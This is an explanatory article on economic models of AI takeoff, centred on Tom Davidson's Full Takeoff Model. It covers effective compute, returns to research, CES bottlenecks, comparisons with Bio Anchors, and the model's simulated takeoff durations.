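# How economic growth, AI software, compute spending and hardware efficiency feed one another in models of AI takeoff

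## The variables, the accounting identity and semi-endogenous growth

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing a modest part of the world's intellectual work to doing nearly all of it. Economists and AI researchers have built several quantitative models of how long that period might last, and some treat AI progress as part of a growing economy. In these models, the world spends part of its output on computer chips and research. Research lowers the price of a calculation and makes AI algorithms more efficient. Better AI takes over some of people's work, which raises output and provides more money for chips and research. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives the fullest account of this loop, in what it calls the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson wrote it at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, building on a 2020 report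 by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which left out most of the loop.

### Four quantities and one identity

The first quantity is gross world product (GWP, or output for short), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, roughly $100 trillion. The other three concern computing. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP per dollar, the measure of hardware efficiency, counts how many of them a dollar of hardware buys. Software means the efficiency of AI algorithms. If developers can train a system today with half the operations that the same system would have needed in 2020, software stands at 2, counting 2020 as 1. Compute spending is the money that goes on computation, either worldwide or for the largest single training run. Davidson multiplies the last three together:

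effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × compute spending

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run, a dollar buys 10^17 operations, and the software level is 10. The run then performs 10^25 physical operations, which do the work of 10^26 operations with 2020 algorithms. The multiplication is true by definition, but it rests on an assumption that could be wrong, that every improvement in algorithms just reduces the number of operations needed, so enough computation would have produced the same AI in 2020. It also leaves out training data, which Davidson lists among the limitations of his framework.

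Growth rates of a product add up. Take logarithms, and the product turns into a sum; the yearly change in the logarithm of a quantity is its growth rate. So:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(compute spending)

Adding growth rates is exact only when they are instantaneous (continuously compounded). A quantity that grows at such a rate g for t years multiplies by e^(gt), and it doubles in 0.69/g years. A rate of 28% therefore means a doubling every 2.5 years and a rise of 32% from one January to the next. The distinction matters at the growth rates common in this literature. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* has an example in which spending grows at 30% and the two efficiencies at 40% each. The sum is 110%, so effective compute triples every year and takes 12.6 years to grow a millionfold. If the same three figures were ordinary year-on-year increases, effective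 compute would multiply by 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 each year, which is a rise of 155% rather than the 110% found by adding them.

Output comes in through the last term. Worldwide compute spending is a share of GWP multiplied by GWP, so:

g(compute spending) = g(spending share) + g(GWP)

If the share follows its old path, each extra percentage point of output growth adds one point to spending growth. In Davidson's illustration, output growth goes from 3% to 7%, so spending growth rises by four points. That is small next to a total of 110%, and for a while the rising share accounts for nearly all of spending growth. But the share can't rise forever. With spending growing at 28% and output at 3%, the share has to grow at 25% a year, and a share that starts at a thousandth of GWP would reach all of GWP in under 28 years. Once the share reaches the highest level investors and governments will tolerate,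 spending can grow only as fast as output.

The computation used in the largest training run depends on one more factor, the fraction of the world's AI computation that goes into that run. A developer can raise this fraction quickly without adding to the world's supply of chips, but it too has a ceiling. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, divides the product further by treating the length of a training run as a separate factor.

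When buyers want more chips than factories can make, extra spending partly pushes up the price. FLOP per dollar then falls as spending rises, and effective compute hardly increases. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson avoids this problem by treating worldwide spending as roughly the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as operations per chip. This simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the effect of demand on chip prices.

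### What research buys

The identity has nothing in it about why software or FLOP per dollar improve. Growth economists' usual answer is semi-endogenous growth: research drives progress, but ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. The central variable is cumulative research input, meaning all the research anyone has done on the problem so far, in researcher-years or in dollars adjusted for inflation. In its simplest form the law is:

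efficiency = k × (cumulative research input)^r

Here k is a constant and r is the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative input doubles efficiency r times, multiplying it by 2^r. In growth rates, g(efficiency) = r × g(cumulative input).

The other common form goes back to the economist Charles Jones, and it follows from the first in two steps. Cumulative input grows each year by that year's research, so its growth rate is annual input divided by cumulative input. And the law, read backwards, gives cumulative input as (efficiency/k)^(1/r). Putting the second into the first:

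g(efficiency) = c × annual research input × efficiency^(−1/r)

with c = r × k^(1/r), another constant. Now the drag is visible. Hold the research staff fixed, and growth falls as efficiency rises, because every gain uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists often write the exponent as φ − 1, where φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones, so that r = 1/(1 − φ).

For example, suppose r is 1. A field has 100 researcher-years of past work and employs 20 people, and its workforce never grows.

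| Efficiency | Cumulative researcher-years | Effort for the latest doubling | Years it took | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 5 | 10% |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 20 | 2.5% |

Progress never stops in this field, but the growth rate keeps halving, and an eightfold gain takes 35 years. To hold growth at 20%, the field would have to expand its staff by 20% a year. The eightfold gain would then take a little over ten years, and the field would employ 160 people by the end.

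How steep the climb is depends on r. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. With r at 5 that is 15% more; with r at one half it is four times as much. To keep efficiency growing at 28% a year, research input has to grow at 5.6% in the first case and at 56% in the second. (Davidson's fitted values put hardware near the easy end and software much lower.)

Twenty researchers rarely get twice as much done in a year as ten, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists call this "stepping on toes" and account for it when fitting the law to data by raising annual input to a power below one. The fitted r also depends on whether input is measured in dollars or people. If researchers' real pay rises by 2% a year, input in dollars grows two percentage points faster than input in people.

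Cumulative research input responds to changes in spending growth with a delay. Suppose real research spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time. The accumulated stock is then worth twenty years of spending at the current rate. If spending growth now rises to 17%, cumulative input speeds up only gradually because the old stock is so large. Davidson finds that its growth passes 10% only after about eight years, and by the same arithmetic it is still a little over 14% after fifteen. A one-off doubling of the annual budget immediately raises the growth of cumulative input from 5% to 10%, but if the budget then returns to 5% growth, cumulative input gradually does too. Efficiency eventually reaches 2^r times what it would have been, but its growth rate is not permanently higher.

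Hardware data partly support this law. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, FLOP per dollar grew at 61% a year from 1970 to 2008 and at 23% from 2008 to 2018, while growth in cumulative semiconductor research slowed from 8.5% to 5.4%. With a constant r, the slowdown in research alone would have reduced the 61% to about 39%. The law therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the slowdown in hardware progress, and the rest must come from a falling r or some other cause. Davidson adopts semi-endogenous growth as the best model of research that economists have, but by "best" he means broadly consistent with the evidence and free of glaring flaws, which is a weaker claim than that the model is well confirmed.

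### Bottlenecks and the CES function

So far research input has been a single number. Once AI does part of the work, a model has to combine AI labour with human labour and equipment, and the result depends on how well one can stand in for another. The standard tool is the CES production function (for constant elasticity of substitution). With two equally important tasks it reads:

output = (½ a^ρ + ½ b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

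where a and b are the amounts of work done on each task and ρ sets how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose a software team has two tasks, writing code and choosing which experiments to run, and both start at 1. AI then multiplies the amount of code, while the same people still choose the experiments and that task stays at 1.

| Ease of substitution | 10 times the code | 100 times | Unlimited code |
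|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 (either task replaces the other) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |
| ρ near 0 (the Cobb-Douglas function) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| ρ = −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| ρ very negative (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ρ is below zero, output has a ceiling, however cheap one input becomes. At ρ = −0.5, which is Davidson's guess for the economy on admittedly weak evidence, the ceiling is four times the starting output, and the team gets most of the way there quite early. The marginal value of code also falls. At the start, 1% more code raises output by 0.5%, but after a hundredfold increase in code, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%. Something similar happened to farming, which shrank as a share of GDP as it mechanised, while the shares of teaching and health care, which are harder to automate, grew.

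Workers can also move to the tasks that limit output, which raises the maximum gain from automation. In Davidson's example, AI automates half of all tasks in an economy that runs on labour alone. The workers move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice the labour. AI does at least as much on each automated task, and output doubles. Unlimited AI on the automated half then raises output by a further factor of four, to eight times the original. In general, when AI automates a fraction x of tasks, output is multiplied by at least 1/(1 − x) and, with ρ at −0.5, by at most the cube of that. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and 1.95, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The 64-fold increase looks implausibly large, and it assumes unlimited computing power and no need for machines or buildings.

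The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions at the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research, all of which include physical capital. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) also uses a CES function, to separate a physical sector from an intelligence sector, arguing that AI scales at the pace of computer science while physical capital and human labour do not. Forecasts differ partly because they assume different values of ρ. If ρ is close to zero, cheap AI should raise output almost without limit, but if ρ is strongly negative, the tasks that remain unautomated should prevent most of that gain.

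### Bio Anchors and its fixed trends

Cotra's 2020 report used the identity but not the research law or any model of automation. It forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra first estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using six comparisons with biology that together span more than twenty orders of magnitude. Then she asked when someone could afford it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, explains that the answer depends on trends in algorithmic progress, the price of computation and the willingness to spend.

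Cotra set each trend from outside the model. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, her best guesses were that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and software every two to three, each until it reached a maximum. Spending on the largest training run also doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. Each of the three components therefore starts by growing at about 28% a year, and effective compute grows at 84% a year, falling to 59% once spending reaches 1% of GDP. A ten-thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 11 years at the faster rate and a little over 15 at the slower one.

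In this set-up, a boom or a depression could change only the ceiling on spending. Software and FLOP per dollar would each keep growing at 28% a year either way. Under the research law with r at 1, this implicitly forecasts that cumulative research on AI algorithms will also grow by 28% a year, whatever happens to the budgets that pay for it. It is a little odd that a model of a leap in economic growth leaves out the effect of growth on the software and hardware progress that leads to it.

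Fixed trends have the advantage of needing few parameters, and because cumulative research changes pace slowly, extrapolating them may not be far wrong over about five years. Extrapolation is harder to justify over the twenty or thirty years that Bio Anchors was written to cover. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said that she had spent most of her time on the training requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. The model doesn't link these inputs, so critics could replace them one at a time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares superforecasters' numbers for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with hers one by one.

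In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson made two main changes to Bio Anchors. He replaced the steady trends in software and hardware with semi-endogenous growth, so that research spending determines how fast each improves, and he let AI automate tasks, including research tasks, long before it can do everything. Research spending and compute spending are each a share of GWP, so output affects effective compute by three routes, quickly through spending on chips and slowly through hardware research and software research. Effective compute in turn affects output through automation. A model with this feedback, unlike Bio Anchors, has to specify how much a one-percentage-point change in output growth changes software, FLOP per dollar and compute spending, after what delay, and how much of the change returns to output.

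## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: how world output becomes compute and research

The Full Takeoff Model is a simulation that runs in time steps. In each step, the program first multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and compute spending to get the effective compute in the largest training run, and this determines which tasks AI can do. Three production functions then turn capital, labour and computing into goods, hardware research and software research. Finally, the program adds the new capital and chips to the world's stocks, raises software and FLOP per dollar according to the research law, and uses the new quantities to start the next step.

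Epoch AI coded the simulation for Davidson, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the parameters and rerun it. The published code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, is labelled as work in progress that needs cleaning up, so the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is the better guide to the structure. In that description, each production function uses capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term. Their outputs determine the capital, compute and automation available at the start of the next step. Labour and general productivity follow paths that Davidson sets in advance.

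### Which tasks AI can do

The *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any work that someone could do remotely or that goes on in the brain, such as a plumber working out where a leak comes from. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts AI as able to do a task only if firms could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year of making that a priority.

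Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations to train, while AI able to do 20% of them would take 10^32. The ratio, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap. He extrapolates to other percentages by a method he calls "pretty hacky". He sets slightly lower training requirements for research tasks, so by the time AI can automate 20% of the work in the economy at large, it may already have automated 40% of the work in hardware and software research.

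Automating a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it. This requirement rarely delays automation, because hardware that can train such a system can also run a huge number of copies. Suppose a training run of 10^32 operations lasts four months and each copy needs 10^16 operations a second. A tenth of the training hardware can then run about 100 million copies.

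Among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain, Davidson ranks the gap second, after the total training requirement. Part of his evidence in the *Takeoff speeds report* comes from language models. GPT-3 took roughly 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2. After using both, he guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

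Studies of brain volume and IQ suggest a narrower gap. They imply that a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger would need a hundred times the compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. Davidson admits that this is a heroic extrapolation. He also raises the good objection that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do. AI is very good at some tasks long before it is passable at others, which widens the gap.

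If developers can teach some jobs with feedback every ten seconds, while others need feedback on a month's work, the second kind could take five orders of magnitude more training. That would widen the gap. But firms may get little use out of AI that does only part of a job. An AI that can write a presentation from a suitably formatted plan is not much help if nobody produces plans in that format. Firms might then automate very little until AI can do nearly everything, which would make the gap small.

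Davidson settles on a gap of four orders of magnitude but would not be surprised by one or eight. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes 2.3 years to cross and a gap of eight takes more than 18. He would guess a gap of two or three orders of magnitude if the training requirement for full automation were only 10^30 operations, and five or six if it were 10^38 or more.

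### Goods, hardware research and software research

The simulation uses CES functions, but Davidson explains them with a simpler Cobb-Douglas version in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Let f be the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated, and let K, L and C be the capital, labour and effective compute that go to each activity. Leaving out constants:

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

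hardware research = K^0.3 × L^(0.7(1−f)) × C^(0.7f)

software research = L^(1−f) × C^f

With f at zero, people do all the cognitive work. As f rises, weight shifts from labour to computing. Capital's weight stays constant because neither people nor AI can replace a building or a machine. The half share in world output comes from the portion of world income that goes to capital, and the 0.3 comes from cost data on research in general rather than on chip research. Davidson leaves out physical labour. He concedes that half is too high a share for cognitive labour in the world economy, but he cares more here about the semiconductor industry, where that share is more plausible.

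In growth rates, the exponents become weights:

g(world output) = 0.5 g(K) + 0.5(1−f) g(L) + 0.5f g(C)

From this we can work out when AI starts to contribute more than the growth of human effort. If effective compute grows by a round 100%, AI contributes f times 100% in software research, which passes the 25% growth of human input when f reaches a quarter. In hardware research it contributes 0.7f times 100%, which passes the 17% growth of human input at about the same level of automation. AI speeds up research well before it adds much to world output, and so to the budget for chips. It contributes only 0.5f times 100% to output growth, so it must automate about 45% of tasks before it adds 22 points, as much as Davidson's assumed growth in chip spending.

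These thresholds are too low because the Cobb-Douglas version leaves out the bottlenecks that come with a negative ρ. Davidson suggests that about 35% might be more realistic for software. In the simulation, a fixed fraction of the work in software research is also running experiments, which only physical computing can do.

Software research takes effect faster than hardware research. A better algorithm works at once on every chip, whereas a better chip design helps only chips not yet made. Suppose the existing stock equals two years' production, and a new design doubles the operations per chip. After one more year of production, total computing power equals four years' production of the old chips instead of three, a gain of a third. The simulation therefore tracks the stock of chips separately from yearly production.

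### What automation adds to output

Leaving capital aside for now, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x), because workers move to the tasks that remain. Any further gain depends on how much AI does on the automated tasks. Suppose it does m times as much work on each of them as people do on each remaining one, where m is at least 1, or else firms would have kept people on the task. Then the CES function gives:

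output multiplier = 1/(1−x) × (x m^ρ + 1 − x)^(1/ρ)

When m is 1, the second factor is 1 and only the gain from moving workers remains. When ρ is negative and m grows without limit, m^ρ approaches zero and the second factor approaches (1−x)^(1/ρ). At Davidson's best guess for ρ, −0.5, that limit is 1/(1−x)². Multiplying it by the first factor gives a maximum of 1/(1−x)³.

| Tasks automated | AI matches people per task | 10 times as much | 100 times as much | Unlimited AI |
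|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 277 | 1,000 |

When few tasks are automated, the amount of AI makes little difference to output. With 20% of tasks automated, AI that does ten times as much work per task as people do provides more than 60% of the extra output that unlimited AI would. With 90% automated, increasing AI's work per task from ten times to a hundred times what people do quadruples output, and most of the possible gain is still to come.

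The formula gives the level of output, so growth depends on how fast x, the share of tasks AI does, rises. If AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to 50% in three years, always doing ten times as much per task, output rises by a factor of 2.75, or 34% a year. The same formula applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of output. Automating half of research tasks at least doubles the research done per year.

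### The limit set by capital

All of this assumed an economy without machines or buildings. If AI took over every cognitive task and the number of AI workers were unlimited, but capital stayed the same, Davidson guesses that world output would rise about sixfold and the yearly amount of hardware research about a hundredfold. He calls these wild guesses. (A footnote in the full report has fourfold for output.)

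The CES function links these limits to assumptions about how easily cognitive work can substitute for capital. If capital's share is 50% and cognitive output rises to M times its old level, world output is multiplied by (0.5 + 0.5 M^ρ)^(1/ρ), which can't exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.5, the limit is fourfold. A sixfold limit implies a ρ of about −0.4. For hardware research, where capital's share is 30%, a hundredfold limit implies a ρ of about −0.26. The much higher limit for research therefore depends more on the assumption that people or AI can more easily make up for limited equipment there than on capital's smaller share. If chip research needs many slow experiments on expensive equipment, a lower limit is probably more appropriate.

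The capital limit greatly reduces the gains in the table. With ρ at −0.4 between capital and cognitive work, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 1.4 to 2.3, compared with 2 to 8 in an economy without capital. Automating 20% of tasks raises output by 12% to 37%.

Some of the lost gain comes back later as firms build more capital. The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that if automating 20% of tasks only concentrates workers on the other 80%, the effective labour supply rises by 25%. Firms eventually accumulate 25% more capital to match, and output ends up 25% higher. By the calculation above, the immediate rise is only about 12%, so around half of the gain comes only after firms invest.

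### Three channels out of world output

Money flows from world output back into AI by three routes in the model, and they differ in strength and speed.

The first is compute spending. Davidson assumes that, once investors take AI seriously, worldwide spending on chips grows at 22% a year while output grows at about 3%. Each extra percentage point of output growth adds one percentage point to the growth in chip spending. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he calls this assumption conservative for a boom that AI causes, since firms would probably use AI in chip factories before restaurants. He lets AI concentrate on hardware and software research, but not on chip manufacturing.

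Physical capital is the second route. The economy reinvests part of its output in machines and buildings, some of which are used for hardware research. Davidson notes in passing that when output growth rises, the capital available for hardware research grows somewhat faster than his assumed 17%. Suppose capital growth rises by two points. Because capital has a weight of 0.3 in the simple formula, the growth of annual hardware research rises by 0.6 points. With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow about three points faster, which is more than the two points that the same change adds directly to growth in chip spending. The full effect would be slow to arrive, because capital takes years to build up and cumulative research takes well over a decade to adjust.

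The third route runs from output to the stock of chips to software. Higher output funds more chips, the chips accumulate, and researchers use some of them for experiments. Experiments depend on physical computing power, so better algorithms don't relieve a shortage. The effect on software depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which is disputed. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a later essay, reports that Whitfill and Wu got very different estimates of the substitution parameter ρ depending on whether they counted all research computing or only the scale of the largest experiments. The same stock of chips is also used to run the AI that does research and to carry out the largest training run. Through these uses, output affects how many tasks AI can do at all.

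| Input | Growth after wake-up | Does it follow world output? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide chip spending | 22% | Yes, point for point |
| Capital in hardware research | 17% | Yes, through the capital stock |
| Computing for software experiments | Follows the chip stock | Yes, with a delay |
| People in hardware research | 17% | No |
| People in software research | 25% | No |
| Share of world computing in the largest run | Doubles or triples each year, up to a cap | No |
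| General labour and productivity | Enough for about 3% output growth | No |

In this model, a boom in output increases spending on chips and equipment but not the number of researchers. The number of people in each kind of research grows at an assumed rate, and the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* confirms that labour doesn't respond to output. Wealthier economies employ more scientists, so output probably affects research more strongly in reality than in the model.

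The model also leaves general productivity out of the feedback loop. AI produces goods and improves chips and algorithms, but it doesn't speed up research in other fields, such as medicine or materials. Davidson defends this omission in the *Takeoff speeds report* by arguing that doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, whereas doubling research only doubles the pace of technical progress, which takes years to double output. He expects that including general research would make takeoff somewhat faster.

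### Wake-up and the growth of investment

Most of the assumed growth rates depend on an event Davidson calls wake-up, when investors and governments notice AI's economic potential and spending starts to grow about as fast as anyone can manage. He expected this to happen at some point because firms were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI in 2022, when he was making his estimates, but he believed that systems well short of full automation could add tens of trillions to world output.

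In the model, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, a threshold Davidson presents as his current best guess. Roughly half of world output pays for labour, so 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year. Human input to hardware research grows at about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% afterwards, while growth in software labour rises from about 20% to 25% a year.

Investors in the model follow the assumed rates whether or not AI is making money, without weighing costs against returns. Davidson has called this a significant weakness.

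In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson bases the growth rates after wake-up on historical comparisons and calls his numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For hardware research, he looks at well-backed efforts. American defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research at 36% from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Research spending at the chip designer NVIDIA and at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, grew at 19% and 17% from 2016 to 2021. Most fields of research grow at 2% to 10%. He picks 17% and would be surprised by less than 8% or more than 35%.

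For chip spending, Davidson averages the midpoints of three rough ranges to get about 22%. He derives 15% to 30% from the revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker; 20% to 30% from munitions production in the Second World War, after a discount because chips are harder to make than shells; and 10% to 25% from the time it takes to build a chip factory. He would not be surprised by anything from 10% to 40%, and says that one significant figure would suit the evidence better.

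Davidson assigns software labour a higher growth rate than hardware research, partly because the field is smaller and partly because it was already growing faster. Tamay Besiroglu had estimated research input from the number of authors publishing in three areas of machine learning. Adjusted for inflation, his figures imply annual growth of 20% in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson starts from the lowest of these and raises it to 25%.

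The largest training run can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's computing. Davidson thinks a single run could realistically use about 10% of a year's worldwide computing, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than that, and he expected it to be only 10 to 100 times smaller by 2030. He writes that the share would triple each year, which is a continuous growth rate of 110%, but in his totals he uses 72% or 75%, which is closer to doubling. At the lower rates, each tenfold increase takes about a year longer.

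With the lower figure, spending on the largest run initially grows at 97% a year, 22% from chip production and 75% from the rising share. Software adds 31% and FLOP per dollar a little over 20%, so effective compute grows at about 150% a year before AI contributes anything. Once the share reaches its ceiling, effective compute growth falls to around 75% a year, then rises slowly as hardware research speeds up.

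### Returns to research

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. For hardware, the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r at 6.7 for 1970 to 2018, but only 4.3 for the last ten years of that period. The price-performance of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, improved by 28% a year between 2006 and 2022 while cumulative research grew by 5.4% a year, so r is 5.2. Davidson uses 5.2 as the current value and lets r fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

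If cumulative hardware research grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88% a year, and double every nine or ten months. Its growth starts far below that pace because so much research has already accumulated. Davidson worries that the forecast is too slow, since investors who had just recognized AI's economic potential might double research budgets at once instead of raising them gradually. But he also doubts whether the field could use that much money productively.

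The software estimate is much shakier. OpenAI found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, a growth rate of 52%. Dividing by the 20% growth of research in computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halves this to 1.25 because, following Cotra, he thinks researchers get quick feedback on a standard image test and would improve more slowly at something nobody has done before. Image recognition may also be unusual because people tend to measure progress where it is fast.

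Both numbers in the division are doubtful. The 20% measures growth in annual research, but the law uses cumulative research, which had probably grown more slowly. That would make r higher. If the input to AI research as a whole grew at closer to 40%, r would be lower. When Davidson runs the simulation with random parameters, he varies software returns from 0.8 to 5. The value strongly affects the results. Undoing the halving alone would bring full automation forward by about three years and also shorten takeoff.

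### Caps on spending

Davidson caps the shares of output that go to chips and to hardware research. He assumes that the world might eventually spend 10% of output on chips, reasoning that if AI did the work of human brains, firms would pay for computing somewhat as they now pay wages. Wages are around 60% of GDP, and he lowers this to 10% to allow for other costs of running AI and for the possibility that machines and materials become the scarce input. If one training run can use a tenth of the world's computing, spending on the largest run is capped at 1% of world output, which was about $1 trillion a year when he wrote.

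Davidson's summary caps spending on hardware research at 1% of world output, and the full report caps it at 3%. The higher cap, about $2.5 trillion, is more than the world then spent on all research. The cap affects how long hardware research can keep growing faster than the economy. If spending starts at $70 billion, or 0.07% of output, and grows 17% a year while output grows 3%, its share of output grows 14% a year. That share reaches 1% after 19 years and 3% after 27.

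In most runs with Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI can do every cognitive task before chip spending reaches its cap. The caps matter more when the training requirement is very high or research returns are poor, because then the simulation runs for decades.

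## What the Full Takeoff Model predicts, and how reviewers tested it

In June 2023, Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median date for full automation in his simulations was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors gives with the same distribution of training requirements. Both figures describe what AI could readily do, and firms might take longer to use it.

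### How eight years became three

The simplest version of the calculation leaves out any help from AI. The two levels of automation are four orders of magnitude (powers of ten) of effective compute apart. Developers can gain one order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. The other three come from growing chip production and better hardware and software, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so gaining all three takes roughly eight years.

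Simulating human investment in more detail lengthens takeoff to about twelve years, because the full model has bottlenecks that the simple sum ignores. Letting AI do some of the work shortens takeoff to about five years. Varying the inputs removes about two more years, one because the typical gap is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, and the other because research might be much easier to automate than other work.

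| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% | Average orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, no help from AI | 8 | 0.5 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 | 0.33 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 | 0.8 |
| Varied inputs, with a narrower typical gap | 4 | 0.8 |
| Research possibly easier to automate | 3 | 1.1 |

Each speed is the gap divided by the time. Automation makes by far the largest change, removing seven years, but that figure combines the effects of faster software research, faster hardware research and higher output.

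The same feedback brings forward the date of full automation. With a training requirement of 10^36 operations, the date moves from 2050 in Bio Anchors to 2044. Davidson estimates that help from early AI brings the date forward by about six years and that faster growth in the share of world output spent on training brings it forward by about two, while other features of the model push it back. Letting AI think for longer brings his date forward by about another five years. OpenAI had found that generating a hundred answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time anyone could train AI that does every task, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies, so developers might use some of it to make up for a smaller training run.

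### Ten thousand runs

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis for Davidson, running the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Each input had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fell between the conservative and best-guess values and half between the best-guess and aggressive values, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. Software returns, for instance, were as likely to fall between 0.8 and 1.25 as between 1.25 and 5. The training requirement came from Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold because automating every task is harder than building transformative AI.

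Draws with fast growth in software research spending usually had fast growth in hardware research spending too, and those with a high training requirement tended to have a wide gap. The program rejected any draw which implied that the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, then redrew every input except the training requirement. This is why the typical gap shrank. If full automation needs relatively little computing, a wide gap would put the computing needed for 20% automation below what systems of the time already used, and those systems plainly couldn't do 20% of the world's cognitive work.

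| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | 20th | Median | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
| Much lower training requirement | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

(The text of Davidson's summary puts the 90th percentile of the main analysis at 11 years, but his table has 12.5.)

The second row uses a distribution of training requirements with a median near 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The median date of full automation then falls from 2043 to 2034, and takeoff also gets shorter. If AI takes less compute to train, a wide gap is less likely. Such AI would also arrive while the largest training run still used a small fraction of the world's chips, so developers could cross much of the gap by raising that fraction. Most takeoffs that last less than a year happen this way, or because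 AI had already automated much of AI research by the time it could do 20% of tasks elsewhere.

The percentiles exclude every run in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100, at least a tenth of the total. These runs presumably have very high training requirements or poor research returns, conditions in which takeoff also tends to be slow, so the upper end of the table is probably too low. Davidson thinks he exaggerated the tails by correlating the inputs too closely, though limiting each input to a chosen range has the opposite effect.

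His own estimates of takeoff length are more spread out than the model's results. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly in case AI improves in a sudden jump. He also generally lengthens takeoff by about 30% to allow for gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new jobs. He makes these adjustments by eye and describes his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

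### The order in which the variables speed up

The 20 per cent starting point is arbitrary, so Davidson also counts backwards from the moment AI could automate everything. His table gives median doubling times in years, with the growth rates they imply in brackets.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 (22%) | 2.7 (26%) | 1.2 (58%) | 0.3 (about 230%) |
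| Software | 2.9 (24%) | 2.4 (29%) | 1.2 (58%) | 0.2 (about 350%) |
| GWP | 21.1 (3.3%) | 8.4 (8%) | 2.4 (29%) | 0.7 (99%) |

Each figure is a separate median, so a column doesn't describe any single run, and rounding makes the last column very rough.

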